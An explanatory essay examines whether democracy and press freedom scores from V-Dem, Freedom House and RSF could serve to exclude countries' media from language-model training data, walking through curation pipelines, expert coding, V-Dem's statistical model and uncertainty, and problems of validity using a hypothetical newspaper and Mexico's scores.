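# Using democracy and press freedom indices to exclude sources from AI training data

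## What it would mean to filter training data by country score

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by predicting the next word in a very large body of text. That text is its training data, and most of it comes from the web. The curation team decides what to include and discards much more than it keeps, mainly spam, fragments and repetition. Some developers also want to discard state propaganda, meaning text that a political authority produces or directs to advance its aims, but people disagree about what counts as propaganda.

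Several organisations publish yearly scores of how democratic each country is or how freely its journalists can work. Nobody can read billions of web pages to find the propaganda in them, so a developer could use these scores as a shortcut, treating the media of low-scoring countries as suspect and removing their text before training starts. Removing everything from a source is called exclusion.

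### How a web page becomes training data

Most pipelines start with Common Crawl, a free archive of the public web. Its crawler follows links from page to page and saves what it finds, and the archive publishes the results as dated snapshots. The raw files contain page code, menus and adverts as well as prose, so software first has to extract the text. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) describes one system for turning these files into clean training data. FineWeb, a cleaned collection that many researchers use, holds over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from snapshots between 2013 and 2025, according to Li, Haider and colleagues' *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

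An early filter checks only a page's address. The pipeline in *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model, drops every page whose address contains a word from a blacklist. This removed 2.3 billion documents, about 1% of the pool, and took less than 2% of the processing time. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on a model trained on English and Chinese web pages, describes a similar block on known malicious domains (the part of an address that identifies the website). A curation team that wanted to exclude a country's newspapers would do it at this stage, and it would take almost no computing.

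The next filters apply to the text itself, and many are crude. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for 34 European languages trained by the Latvian company Tilde. Its filters remove any document with fewer than 50 words, more than 11% digits by character, or a share of punctuation below 1.2% or above 8%. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, the rule-based steps together removed 76% of the pool. Rules like these cannot recognise text that is well punctuated but empty. *FLUX* (2026) argues that developers typically need a classifier for that, a smaller model that scores each page. The JoyAI pipeline has a further classifier for "policy-prohibited data", so at least one developer already removes text for its content as well as its quality.

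Then the team removes duplicates. Heavy repetition makes a model worse and more likely to memorise passages, according to *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a paper on a collection of openly licensed text. Tilde's software compares runs of five words. It marks a paragraph as a duplicate once more than half of its runs have already appeared elsewhere, and drops the whole document once more than half of its paragraphs are duplicates. FineWeb's makers looked for duplicates only within each snapshot, which leaves many copies of the same news article in place. Li and colleagues found 118 million articles from state and public media in FineWeb and its multilingual companion; removing duplicates across the whole collection would leave 58 million.

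The last step is mixing, in which the team decides how often each kind of text appears in training. Tilde repeated its 9.8 billion tokens of Latvian until they totaled 22.9 billion, so that English would not overwhelm the smaller language. A team that distrusts a source can instead use its text less often, and excluding the source means reducing that frequency to zero.

The amount of text affected depends on the language. Li and colleagues estimate that state and public media make up 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each snapshot, but 17.8% of all pages in Uyghur. These figures understate the reach of a filter by country, which would also exclude privately owned newspapers. Even a small share may matter. Li and colleagues cite work by Waight and colleagues in which further training on Chinese state-coordinated news made models' answers more favorable to China's government.

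### The three indices

V-Dem, short for Varieties of Democracy, is a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Its dataset covers over 600 attributes of democracy in 202 countries and territories, going back to 1789, according to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). Many of these attributes call for judgement. Anyone can look up a parliament's legal right to investigate the government, but it is harder to tell whether the parliament uses that right, and V-Dem typically puts such questions to five experts for each country and year. Its main score, the Liberal Democracy Index, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with the limits on executive power. V-Dem also sorts countries into four types: closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies and liberal democracies. It recalculates the entire dataset every year, so a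 country's score for 2015 can change in 2026.

Freedom House, an American non-profit organisation, has published *Freedom in the World* since 1973. Its analysts score each of 195 countries and 13 territories from 0 to 4 on 25 questions, 10 about political rights and 15 about civil liberties, for a maximum of 100 points. The totals for political rights and civil liberties count equally in determining whether a country is Free, Partly Free or Not Free. *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives the United States 81 points, Hungary 65, India 62, Russia 12 and China 9. The scores measure the rights people have in practice, so a country can lose points because of insurgents as well as its government. According to Freedom House's *FAQ*, a government's actions abroad do not affect its own country's score.

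The third index covers only journalism. Reporters Without Borders (RSF) has ranked countries by press freedom since 2002 and now covers 180 countries and territories. The Communication Initiative's *World Press Freedom Index*, a summary of the method RSF adopted in 2022, describes a tally of abuses against journalists and media outlets and a questionnaire for specialists such as reporters, academics and human rights defenders. RSF uses these to calculate five scores, for the political, legal, economic and sociocultural setting and for safety, and weights them equally in a total between 0 and 100. The total places a country in one of five categories: good, satisfactory, problematic, difficult or very serious. Norway ranks first and Eritrea last in the *2026 RSF Index*.

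All three publishers rate countries or territories, not individual newspapers, broadcasters or websites. At their most detailed, the ratings separate places such as Hong Kong, which RSF ranks 140th, from mainland China, which it ranks 178th.

### Five steps, and one newspaper

Using such a score to remove a web page takes five steps. A hypothetical example is the *Kestria Courier*, a privately owned daily in a country called Kestria. Police arrested two of the paper's reporters last year after they wrote about a minister's property deals.

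1. Experts judge the country. Specialists answer RSF's questions about journalism in Kestria, and RSF tallies the abuses there. Both arrests go into the tally.
2. The publisher computes a score. Kestria gets 48 points out of 100, a little less than it would have had without the arrests.
3. The curation team applies a cut-off, the score below which it treats a country's media as suspect. It has picked 50, so Kestria falls short by two points.
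4. The country's outlets receive a source label. The team draws up a list of Kestrian media and their domains. The government's own daily and the *Courier* get the same mark, because the mark follows from the country.
5. The address filter removes their text. Every page on the *Courier*'s domain goes, including the football results, the shipping news and the article about the minister. A government editorial that a website in some high-scoring country has reprinted stays in.

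Kestria is an unfavourable case for filtering by country score. In a country where the state directs every outlet, filtering by country score would exclude the same papers as judging each one separately. But in a country like Kestria, which has an independent paper, harassment of that paper lowers the country's score and so helps to exclude the paper from the training data.

The third step also matters a lot, because the publishers created their categories to describe the world and a curation team has to choose among them. The table shows how many countries and territories would fall below some obvious cutoffs. The V-Dem figure comes from Nord and colleagues, the Freedom House figures from Democracy Without Borders (2026), and the first RSF figure from RSF's own percentage. The last row is based on the "three in four" in DW's *World press freedom hits new low as authoritarianism rises* (2026).

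| Index | Line | Below the line |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem | Autocracy | 92 of 179 |
| Freedom House | Not Free | 67 of 208 |
| Freedom House | Partly Free or worse | 119 of 208 |
| RSF | Difficult or worse | 94 of 180 |
| RSF | Problematic or worse | about 135 of 180 |

Only one of these cutoffs would keep India's newspapers in the training data. Freedom House rates the country Partly Free, V-Dem classifies it as an autocracy, and RSF ranks it 157th. Countries within a single category can also differ considerably, according to Freedom House's *Freedom in the World Research Methodology* (2025).

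A country's press freedom ranking can change a lot in a few years. According to GIJN's *2026 World Press Freedom Index Drops to 25-Year Low* (2026), Brazil has climbed 58 places in RSF's ranking since 2022 and Argentina has fallen 69. Web snapshots go back more than a decade, so a team that applied this year's scores to all of them would judge an Argentine article from 2014 by the state of the Argentine press in 2026.

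### A variable in research and a rule for single cases

A country score has to meet very different requirements in a training data filter than in research. The fact that political scientists use these scores all the time therefore doesn't show that they are good enough for filtering.

Researchers usually use an index as one variable among several. CNTI, a research centre on news and technology, combines figures from V-Dem, RSF and Freedom House with data on population and technology in one table of 199 countries and markets. *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (2025) asked language models RSF's survey questions about each country and compared their answers with the index. If RSF has misjudged one country, the comparison for that country will be wrong, but the pattern across all of them will barely change.

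Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that each country's score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The average over 100 countries then has a standard error of 5/√100, or half a point. If a researcher uses the scores to predict something else, such as trust in the news, and the true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the errors multiply the estimated slope by 20²/(20² + 5²), or about 0.94. The slope is then about 6% too shallow, which is acceptable for most studies.

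Suppose a developer uses the same scores to exclude every country that scores below 50. A country whose true score is 52 should stay in, but it is excluded whenever error lowers its score by more than 2 points. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, this happens about 34% of the time. Errors in other countries' scores don't offset the mistake. The rule removes all of the country's newspapers from the training data at once, and later filtering steps don't restore them.

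In research too, averaging reduces errors that are independent of one another but not a bias that all the experts share. Researchers can at least build the uncertainty into their calculations, using the range V-Dem publishes around each estimate. V-Dem recommends the main version of its indicators for regression analysis, the statistical method behind the slope above. It also offers versions in ordered categories and intends its data for policymakers as well as academics, so nothing in its guidance forbids a practical use. A careful curation team could use the ranges too, and exclude a country only if its whole range lay below the cut-off. That would protect many borderline countries from exclusion through random error, though it would not help the *Courier* if Kestria's low score were correct.

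### A proposal, so far

Filtering by country score is best treated as a proposal, because a search of recent technical papers found no laboratory that has published a pipeline that uses a democracy or press freedom index to exclude sources. A company could still use one without disclosing it. The published pipelines for Common Crawl are largely alike, as *FLUX* observes, and mostly rely on general rules about repetition, language and quality. The nearest case is TildeOpen, whose developers used official blacklists and a topic filter to remove Russian propaganda. They know of no earlier model that did anything similar.

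The merits of filtering by country score depend first on whether experts who judge the same country agree, and whether their answers measure anything close to propaganda. Even a perfect score for Kestria would describe only the country, so someone would still have to show that it applies to the *Courier*. A company that excludes a country's press also decides on behalf of everyone who later uses the model and the journalists whose work it leaves out, and it may lack the authority to do so even if every label is correct.

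## How expert judgements become a country score, and how far the experts agree

V-Dem documents its method in more detail than Freedom House or RSF. It releases each coder's answers and the program that combines them, so an outsider can trace a country's score back to the individual judgements. Freedom House and RSF also depend on expert judgement, but they publish much less about how far their experts disagree.

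### The coders

V-Dem tries to find at least five coders for every country and question. For the 2026 data it recruited an average of 5.1 per country and survey (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, *V-Dem Methodology v16*, 2026). Each survey is a set of questions on one topic, such as the courts or the media. Very few people know more than four of these topics well enough to answer, so V-Dem has used about 38 coders per country over the years.

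Three-quarters of the coders have a doctorate, and about 70% work at a university. V-Dem rejects candidates with close ties to a political party or to senior officials. To avoid a Western bias, it also has a rule that at least three of the five coders should be citizens or permanent residents of the country they judge. It makes exceptions where it cannot find qualified people who are independent of the government, or where taking part could endanger them. The exceptions therefore probably include some of the most repressive countries, whose media a filter would be most likely to exclude.

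V-Dem keeps the coders' names secret, mainly for their safety. It also worries about interference, because international assessments use its data and some governments would like to influence the result. A filter that excluded newspapers by country score would give those governments another reason to interfere. Because the names are secret, nobody outside the project can check whether a country's five coders are impartial.

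Each coder fills in an online questionnaire without seeing anyone else's answers, and rates their confidence in each answer on a scale up to 100. V-Dem then looks for suspicious patterns, such as a coder who gives the same answer to many questions when other coders' answers vary. Over ten years, it has removed the ratings of fewer than a dozen of some 5,000 coders.

A more common problem is that coders leave. For a few combinations of country and question, V-Dem has been unable to keep five coders. V-Dem's *Cautionary Notes* for an earlier release warn that departures can shift a country's estimate even when nothing in the country has changed, and advise against relying on estimates based on too few coders. The dataset gives the number of ratings behind each estimate, so a curation team could at least check for these.

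### A question about censorship

One of V-Dem's questions asks whether the government tries, directly or indirectly, to censor print or broadcast media. CNTI's *World Press Freedom Scores Fall Back to 1993 Levels* uses this question to track press freedom over time. In paraphrase, the coder chooses one of five answers:

- 0: The government censors directly and routinely.
- 1: It censors indirectly, but still routinely.
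- 2: It censors directly, but only on especially sensitive issues.
- 3: It censors indirectly, and only on especially sensitive issues.
- 4: It rarely tries to censor major media at all, and it usually punishes officials who do.

Coders who know the same facts about the two arrests in Kestria, the hypothetical country from the previous section, could easily give different answers just because they interpret the word "routine" differently. One might see the arrests as a direct attack on reporting about a sensitive issue and answer 2. Another might think that two arrests in a year are enough to count as routine and answer 0.

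Statisticians use the term "differential item functioning" when people with the same view of a case place it at different points on the scale. Coders also make random mistakes, such as missing an arrest or trusting a bad source. Strictness can be corrected because a coder applies it consistently, but random mistakes can only be averaged out.

A simple average of the five answers would mix the coders' strictness with the government's treatment of journalists. If Kestria's coders were all strict and a neighbouring country's were all lenient, Kestria would get the lower score even if both governments treated their journalists the same way. Adding more strict coders in Kestria would not correct this.

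Such disagreements are also hard to settle afterwards. Coders give a number without recording the facts behind it, as Maerz and Weidmann point out in *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)*. A reader who sees a 0 and a 2 for the same year can't tell whether the coders disagreed about what a word meant or had heard of different events. Maerz and Weidmann propose that language models compile referenced background information for coders to verify.

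### Comparing coders who know different countries

To measure how strict each coder is, V-Dem needs cases that many coders have judged, but most coders know only one country well. Its main solution is the anchoring vignette, a short description of an imaginary country. For example, a vignette for the censorship question might describe a country where newspapers criticise the president freely, but an official telephones the editors before every election. Everyone who reads it has the same facts, so a coder who rates it lower than others do is probably stricter.

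V-Dem introduced 116 vignettes for 31 questions in its 2015–16 update, and has since extended them to nearly all questions that coders answer. They are optional for most coders, though response rates among returning coders have often come close to 80%. Some vignettes work badly because coders can't agree on which imaginary country is freer. In 2018 V-Dem replaced the worst-performing vignettes, about a fifth of the total.

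Some coders also rate a second real country over a long period, which V-Dem calls bridge coding. About 600 coders, or 12% of the total, have done this. If a bridge coder rates both Kestria and its neighbour, the model can use those ratings to compare the two countries' groups of coders. Coppedge and colleagues say that this overlap is still too small to make countries fully comparable, which is a serious limitation for a filter that applies one cut-off to all of them.

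### The statistical model

Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, describe how V-Dem combines the answers. They assume that each country has a true level of, say, freedom from censorship in a given year, which nobody can observe directly. This level, z, lies on a continuous scale where 0 is roughly the average of all countries and years. A coder perceives z with some random error and then picks a category according to personal thresholds. The probability that coder r chooses category k is

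P = Φ(γᵣ,ₖ − βᵣz) − Φ(γᵣ,ₖ₋₁ − βᵣz)

Here Φ is the normal distribution function. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, so Φ(0) is 0.5. The coder's reliability is β, which is 1 divided by the typical size of the coder's errors. The coder's threshold for moving from one category to the next is τ, and γ is τ multiplied by β.

In a simple example, two coders, Mira and Tomas, rate a country with z = 0.2 as either "not free" or "free". Both have a β of 1. Mira answers "free" when she perceives a level above 0, so her probability of answering "free" is 1 − Φ(0 − 0.2), or 0.58. Tomas is stricter and has a threshold of 0.5, so his probability is 1 − Φ(0.5 − 0.2), or 0.38. Mira will therefore probably rate the country "free" and Tomas will probably rate it "not free", even though their errors are the same typical size.

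One answer from each coder is not enough to tell whether Tomas said "not free" because he is strict or because he made a mistake. The difference appears only when they judge many cases, such as vignettes at different levels. The table shows each coder's probability of answering "free". It adds a third coder, Lev, who has the same threshold as Mira but makes errors four times as large, so his β is 0.25.

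| True level of the case | Mira (threshold 0, β = 1) | Tomas (threshold 0.5, β = 1) | Lev (threshold 0, β = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| −0.5 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.65 |

Tomas says "free" less often than Mira at every level, but he still distinguishes sharply between bad cases and good ones, so his answers are as useful as hers once the model has estimated his threshold. Lev's answers hardly depend on the case. He calls a very unfree country free about a third of the time, and estimating his threshold doesn't correct for that, so the model gives his answers less weight.

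V-Dem has to estimate each coder's threshold and reliability together with the countries' levels, by searching for the combinations of values that best fit all the answers. Because the model estimates reliability from agreement between coders, someone who repeatedly disagrees with the others in ways a different threshold can't explain will look unreliable and lose influence, even if they are right.

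The data alone are too thin to determine every threshold, so Pemstein and colleagues assume that coders' thresholds cluster around an average for their country, and that these national averages cluster around a world average. They chose the amount of variation to allow after much experimentation, but still call it "somewhat arbitrary". The model's starting estimate for each country is the average of its coders' raw answers, weighted by their stated confidence. Where vignettes and bridge coders provide little information, the final estimate stays close to the starting one and still reflects any strictness the country's coders share.

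### The interval around the estimate

V-Dem publishes each estimate with an interval that has a 68% chance of containing the true level and a 32% chance of missing it. If the distribution is roughly normal, the interval extends about one standard deviation in each direction.

The width of the interval depends heavily on the number of coders. If all the coders had a β of 1 and their perceptions could be observed directly, the starting guess would count for as much as one additional coder, and the standard deviation with n coders would be 1/√(1 + n). That is 0.41 with five coders, 0.50 with three and 0.71 with one. Real intervals are wider because the data include only the category each coder picked. V-Dem generally has a single coder per country for years before 1900, so its estimates for those years are much less certain.

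To avoid intervals that are too narrow, V-Dem treats any period in which no coder changes a rating as a single observation. Many coders give the same answer for decades, for example when they rate northern European countries after 1945. If every year counted separately, the coders would seem to have agreed dozens of times and would look extremely reliable.

The interval doesn't account for errors that all the coders share. Suppose that everyone who rates the country with z = 0.2 relies on the same misleading news reports and perceives it as 0.3 lower than it is. Mira's probability of answering "free" falls from 0.58 to 0.46, the same as if she accurately perceived a country at −0.1. The two situations produce the same answers, so nobody can distinguish them from the answers alone. Even with fifty such coders, the simplified calculation would give an estimate near −0.1 with a standard deviation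 of only 0.14, and the true value would be well outside the interval.

Vignettes don't solve this problem. Researchers can use them to detect that Kestria's coders are strict, because the coders also rate an imaginary country, but not that the coders are wrong about Kestria, because a vignette supplies the facts and leaves only the choice of category. Pemstein and colleagues write that the model "largely assumes away" biases other than differences in thresholds. Such a bias could come from a shared source of information or from general pessimism about democracy. It is more dangerous for a filter than a difference in thresholds, because it can move a country below the cut-off while the narrow interval makes the result look certain.

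### From single questions to the main score

The model produces a separate estimate for each question, and V-Dem combines these estimates into indices. According to CNTI, V-Dem's freedom of expression index uses nine questions, including ones on media censorship, harassment of journalists and self-censorship. This index is one of five components of the Electoral Democracy Index. The others measure clean elections, freedom of association, the right to vote and whether elected officials hold power.

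V-Dem calculates the Electoral Democracy Index in two ways and takes the mean. The first is a weighted average of the five components, in which freedom of expression counts for a quarter and a good score on one component can make up for a bad score on another. The second multiplies all five together, so that a single bad score pulls down the result.

A country that scored 0.8 on every component would get an overall score of 0.56. If a government crackdown on the press then lowered its freedom of expression score to 0.4, the weighted average would drop from 0.8 to 0.7 and the product from 0.33 to 0.16, for a new overall score of 0.43. V-Dem treats 0.5 as a rough minimum for an electoral democracy, so a severe enough attack on expression can change a country's category even if its elections stay the same.

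The Liberal Democracy Index, which V-Dem uses as its main score, adds the limits on executive power. With P for the Electoral Democracy Index and L for these liberal protections, the formula is

0.25 × P^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × P^1.585 × L

V-Dem chose the exponent so that a country with a P of 0.5 and perfect liberal protections would score 0.5. In the example, if L stayed at 0.8, the crackdown would lower the main score from 0.46 to 0.37.

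The choice of formula has little effect on how countries rank. Coppedge and colleagues tried several other ways of combining the five electoral components, and the results correlated with the official version at between 0.94 and 0.99. But formulas that rely more on multiplication gave lower scores on average. A team using a fixed cut-off such as 0.5 would therefore exclude more countries under some formulas than others.

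To estimate the uncertainty in a country's score, V-Dem draws hundreds of plausible values for each question from its model, recalculates the score with each set and reports the spread of the results as an interval. The interval reflects disagreement among coders about individual questions, but not errors they all share.

### Freedom House and RSF

Freedom House reaches its scores through discussion. An analyst writes a report on a country, proposes a score for each question, and defends those scores at a review meeting with outside advisers and the organisation's staff. They agree on the published scores together, but the staff are responsible for final decisions.

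A meeting like this can correct errors that V-Dem's coders might all repeat. An adviser who knows the region may notice that the analyst overlooked a new press law or judged one country more harshly than its neighbours. Freedom House also publishes written reasons for its scores, which V-Dem's coders don't provide. A newspaper editor in Kestria could read those reasons and dispute them.

The disadvantage is that the process leaves no independent judgements to compare. If one adviser argued for a 3 but everyone settled on a 2, the published table shows only the 2. Participants may also defer to a senior colleague or to whoever knows the country best. That may well improve the score, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence that the score is right than agreement among five people who never spoke to each other.

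Freedom House also starts from the previous year's scores and typically changes a score only when events justify it. This keeps scores stable from year to year, but that stability is weak evidence that they are reliable, because the reviewers already know the earlier ones.

RSF adds a count of abuses to its questionnaire. The count's advantage over pure judgement is that two people applying the same rules to the same records should get the same number. But abuses are easier to record in some countries than in others, and the count may be low where the state has already silenced the press, because few reporters are left to arrest. The questionnaire is meant to cover what the count misses.

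RSF weights its five scores equally, so arrests that lowered Kestria's safety score by ten points would lower its total by two, the margin by which it missed the cut-off.

Like V-Dem's experts, the people who answer RSF's questionnaire may differ in how strictly they judge. Different people answer for different countries, and one group may see serious political pressure where another would see normal politics. RSF's published method describes no vignettes or statistical adjustment for such differences.

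### How closely the experts agree

Researchers usually summarise inter-coder reliability as a coefficient, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. None of the three publishers gives such a coefficient when describing its method.

| Publisher | What it releases about agreement | Overall coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem | Individual ratings, a reliability estimate for each coder, 68% intervals | None in its methodology |
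| Freedom House | Agreed scores and written reasons | None in its methodology |
| RSF | Final scores and rankings | None in its methodology |

V-Dem is by far the most open of the three, since anyone can download its experts' ratings and calculate a coefficient of agreement for any question. Nobody can do that from the scores Freedom House and RSF publish. Their experts may agree very closely, but a curation team would have to trust that they do.

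V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index correlates at 0.90 with Freedom House's political rights score, according to Coppedge and colleagues. This correlation compares two finished indices across many countries, so it doesn't show how far the coders for each country agree. It can be high even if the coders for some countries disagree badly. The two sets of experts may also read the same reports, so their scores may not be independent.

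A single coefficient could mislead in a similar way. Two coders like Mira, each with a threshold of 0 and a β of 1, will give the same answer about 96% of the time when they judge a very free country with a true level of 2. For a country at 0.2, they will agree only 51% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing. A set of countries with many clear cases would therefore produce a high coefficient even if the coders were close to guessing about the countries near the line, where the choice of cut-off matters.

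V-Dem's coders agreed much more about political killings in some cases than in others. They unanimously placed Germany during the Holocaust and Cambodia during its genocide in the lowest category. For other years in Cambodia, they differed so much that the estimates often spanned three of the five categories. In the Netherlands, simple averages with 95% confidence intervals did not clearly separate the Nazi occupation from the years before and after it. V-Dem's model separated them by adjusting for differences in coders' strictness and giving unreliable coders less weight.

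This is good evidence that the model improves on a simple average, at least where the right answer is historically well established. It is weaker evidence about present-day censorship, because coders rating the occupation of the Netherlands can draw on decades of scholarship, while those rating Kestria this spring must judge last year's arrests from news reports and personal knowledge.

V-Dem might be able to raise reliability by choosing its coders differently. *What makes experts reliable?* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2019) examines whether coders' reliability is related to their personal characteristics and way of working. It takes six V-Dem questions at random and estimates each coder's reliability with a model of the kind described above. Most characteristics, including gender, had no consistent relationship with reliability. Coders who were attentive, confident and familiar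 with the context tended to be more reliable.

The result suggests that V-Dem's reliability would not change much if it recruited a different mix of men and women. But the study measures reliability by how well a coder's answers fit the overall pattern of answers, so it can't show whether attentive and confident coders are closer to the truth or only closer to one another. A group of coders could be perfectly reliable in this sense and still rate some countries too low, and V-Dem has found that coders judge their own countries more harshly than outsiders do.

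### Countries close to a boundary

A country's category is uncertain if its V-Dem interval crosses the boundary between two of the four regime types. Nord and colleagues mark 44 of the 179 countries (about a quarter) in the data for 2025 as uncertain in this way.

| Boundary | Countries whose interval crosses it |
|---|---|
| Liberal democracy and electoral democracy | 19 |
| Electoral democracy and electoral autocracy | 21 |
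| Electoral autocracy and closed autocracy | 4 |

The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada are among the 19 on the line between liberal and electoral democracy. V-Dem classifies all three as electoral democracies, but any of them could belong in the higher category. It classifies France as a liberal democracy that could belong in the lower one. A filter that kept only the media of liberal democracies would exclude American newspapers and keep French ones, although both countries' classifications are uncertain.

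A team is more likely to set its cut-off at the line between democracy and autocracy. Of the 21 countries whose side of that line is uncertain, V-Dem counts 13 as democracies, including Kenya, Nigeria and Malaysia, and 8 as autocracies, including Indonesia and Mexico. Its best estimate is 92 autocracies in total, but the number could be anywhere from 84 to 105. A team that excluded only countries whose whole interval lay on the autocratic side would exclude 84.

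These counts depend on the 68% interval, which is fairly narrow. A country whose interval just touches the boundary still has about a 16% chance of belonging on the other side. A 95% interval would be nearly twice as wide and put more countries in doubt. Freedom House and RSF publish no intervals, so nobody can make the same count for their categories, but their classifications of borderline countries are not necessarily more certain.

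Countries whose classification is uncertain also change sides. V-Dem's 2025 report had 17 countries on the line between democracy and autocracy, as Democracy Without Borders noted. Among them, Albania and Mexico were on the democratic side, and Guyana, Mauritius and Mongolia were on the autocratic side. A year later all five had switched. A filter that excluded autocracies would have removed newspapers from Guyana, Mauritius and Mongolia in 2025 and readmitted them in 2026, when it would have removed those from Albania and Mexico. Some of these changes may reflect real political events, but only Mauritius has moved clear of the line, and V-Dem still can't say with confidence which side the other four are on.

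## Whether the scores measure what a propaganda label needs

An accurate measurement can still be useless for a particular decision, so measurement theory treats validity as a property of how a score is used, not of the score itself. A democracy index that is valid for comparing Europe with Asia can still be invalid for choosing which newspapers to train a language model on.

Agreement among experts doesn't settle whether a use of their scores is valid. *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a deliberately silly measure that treats a country as democratic if its name contains the word "democratic". Everyone who applied the rule would get the same results, including that the Democratic People's Republic of Korea is a democracy.

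The best kind of data also depends on the purpose. According to the Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025), expert assessments are useful for comparing countries and following trends, while records of individual events show what happens in more detail. A propaganda label needs even more detail, because it applies to one outlet or one article.

### Press freedom and propaganda

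According to DW, RSF defines press freedom as journalists' ability to choose, produce and distribute news in the public interest, free from political, economic, legal and social interference and from threats to their safety. This definition concerns the conditions in which journalists work, whereas a propaganda label describes a text. People who use the label usually mean that a state directed the text, that the text misleads readers, or both. These claims are separate, because a ministry can dictate an accurate flood warning and a private newspaper can mislead readers without government help.

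The scores also rest on different evidence than a propaganda label would. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2025), a paper on using language models to rate countries, distinguishes coding tasks by how much of the necessary material the coder receives. Someone labeling a social media post is given the post, while a specialist rating Kestria has to decide which laws, arrests and news reports matter. The specialist can conclude that the police harass journalists without reading any articles in the *Courier*.

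Censorship differs from propaganda because it stops journalists from publishing something, rather than supplying or commissioning what they publish. A censored newspaper may leave out a story about a minister's property deals and still write everything else itself.

A press freedom index and a list of state media could sometimes conflict. In its 2025 report, RSF criticised the Trump administration for abruptly ending funding for the agency that runs Voice of America and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, and GIJN notes that RSF treated this as an attack on the free press. A filter meant to remove government-funded media might well exclude both broadcasters. RSF's position is reasonable, since a newsroom can take public money and keep control of its reporting, but it shows that RSF is not trying to measure how much of a country's news comes from the state.

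The scores still contain some relevant information, because a government that directs newspapers will often also censor and intimidate journalists. *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science* (Crasnow, 2025) lists some of the V-Dem questions closest to propaganda, which cover media bias, criticism of the government and the range of perspectives that journalists present. A curation team could use only these questions instead of the overall score, but the answers would still describe a whole country's media rather than a single newspaper.

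### Mexico's five scores

Mexico ranks 122nd of 180 in RSF's 2026 index, which puts it in the "difficult" category. The table gives the five scores behind this ranking, as listed by State Media Monitor, a database of government-run media. For each score, the last column gives an example of a problem that could lower it even if the state directed none of the country's news.

| RSF score | Mexico, 2026 | A possible cause other than state direction |
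|---|---|---|
| Political | 45.95 | Politicians attack reporters in speeches |
| Economic | 40.12 | Newspapers can't afford enough staff |
| Legal | 57.26 | Courts fail to protect reporters |
| Sociocultural | 51.49 | The public distrusts journalists |
| Safety | 31.35 | Criminals murder reporters |
| **Total** | **45.23** | |

Safety is the weakest of the five by almost nine points. RSF's *Mexico* (2025) counts ten journalists killed in President Claudia Sheinbaum's first year in office, although her government has taken a less hostile tone towards the media than its predecessors. Freedom House describes severe violence by organised criminals, along with human rights abuses by officials and others. The murder of a reporter is a good reason to lower a country's press freedom score, whoever is responsible, but it gives little reason to suspect that the government wrote the reporter's articles.

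The total is a simple average of five scores. If the other four stayed the same, a safety score of about 55 would raise Mexico's total to 50, the cut-off in the Kestria example. Mexican newspapers would then stay in the training data even if their content had not changed.

Violence is only part of the explanation, because Mexico's political and economic scores are also below 50. A low economic score can be a sign of propaganda if newspapers depend on government advertising and adjust their coverage to keep it. But the total doesn't distinguish a newspaper that gives in to this pressure from one that resists it. In the 2025 index, Mexico ranked 84th on the political score and 124th overall, according to Nomad Watch, a website that compiles country statistics. A team that used the political score because it was concerned about political control would have ranked Mexico 40 places higher than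 a team that used the total.

Mexico does have state-controlled media. State Media Monitor moved the television channels Canal Once and Canal 22 into that category in 2023 and 2024, respectively, and added SRCI, a network of indigenous-language radio stations, in 2026. A curation team could exclude those broadcasters by name and keep the country's privately owned newspapers.

Palestine, a more extreme case, ranked 163rd in the 2025 index. GIJN reports that hundreds of journalists have been killed there while covering the war in Gaza. A filter based on the total score would exclude the surviving reporters' work partly because it was dangerous to produce.

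### Concepts and weights

An average can also make a country look too good. Suppose the government of a country next to Kestria edits every front page. It pays its journalists well and never arrests them, because they never write anything it dislikes. RSF might give the country 10 for politics, 65 for economics, 45 for law, 60 for the sociocultural setting and 90 for safety. The average would be 54, so the country's newspapers would stay in the training data, while the *Courier* would be excluded because Kestria scores 48.

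Gerardo Munck and Jay Verkuilen described the general problem in a 2002 article on democracy indices. As Knutsen and colleagues summarise the article, an index designer should first define the concept, then find indicators for each part of it without counting the same thing twice, and then choose a way of combining them that follows from the concept. For example, if a country can't be democratic without free elections, the designer should multiply the scores instead of averaging them.

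Munck and Verkuilen found that Freedom House did not clearly define democracy, used several redundant indicators and combined them using a simple rule it did not justify. They preferred a yes-or-no measure based on contested elections, which had a clear definition but covered very little. Freedom House has since reworded some of its questions, so the criticism may not fully apply to its current method.

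RSF's equal weights are defensible for measuring press freedom, because poverty, bad laws and violence can each prevent a journalist from working. They make much less sense for identifying propaganda, because if a state writes a newspaper's articles, the safety of its reporters doesn't make the articles any more independent.

### How far rival indices disagree

*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, 2024) rescales three democracy indices to run from 0 to 1 and averages each over the same 167 countries. One is Polity, a long-running index whose data end in 2018.

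| Index | 2005 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, Electoral Democracy Index | 0.518 | 0.521 | 0.494 |
| Polity | 0.682 | 0.705 | no data |
| Freedom House | 0.586 | 0.550 | 0.526 |

Between 2005 and 2018 the average country became slightly more democratic according to Polity and less democratic according to Freedom House, while V-Dem's average barely changed. The indices also differ in the level of their scores, so a cut-off of 0.5 would be much stricter on one than on another.

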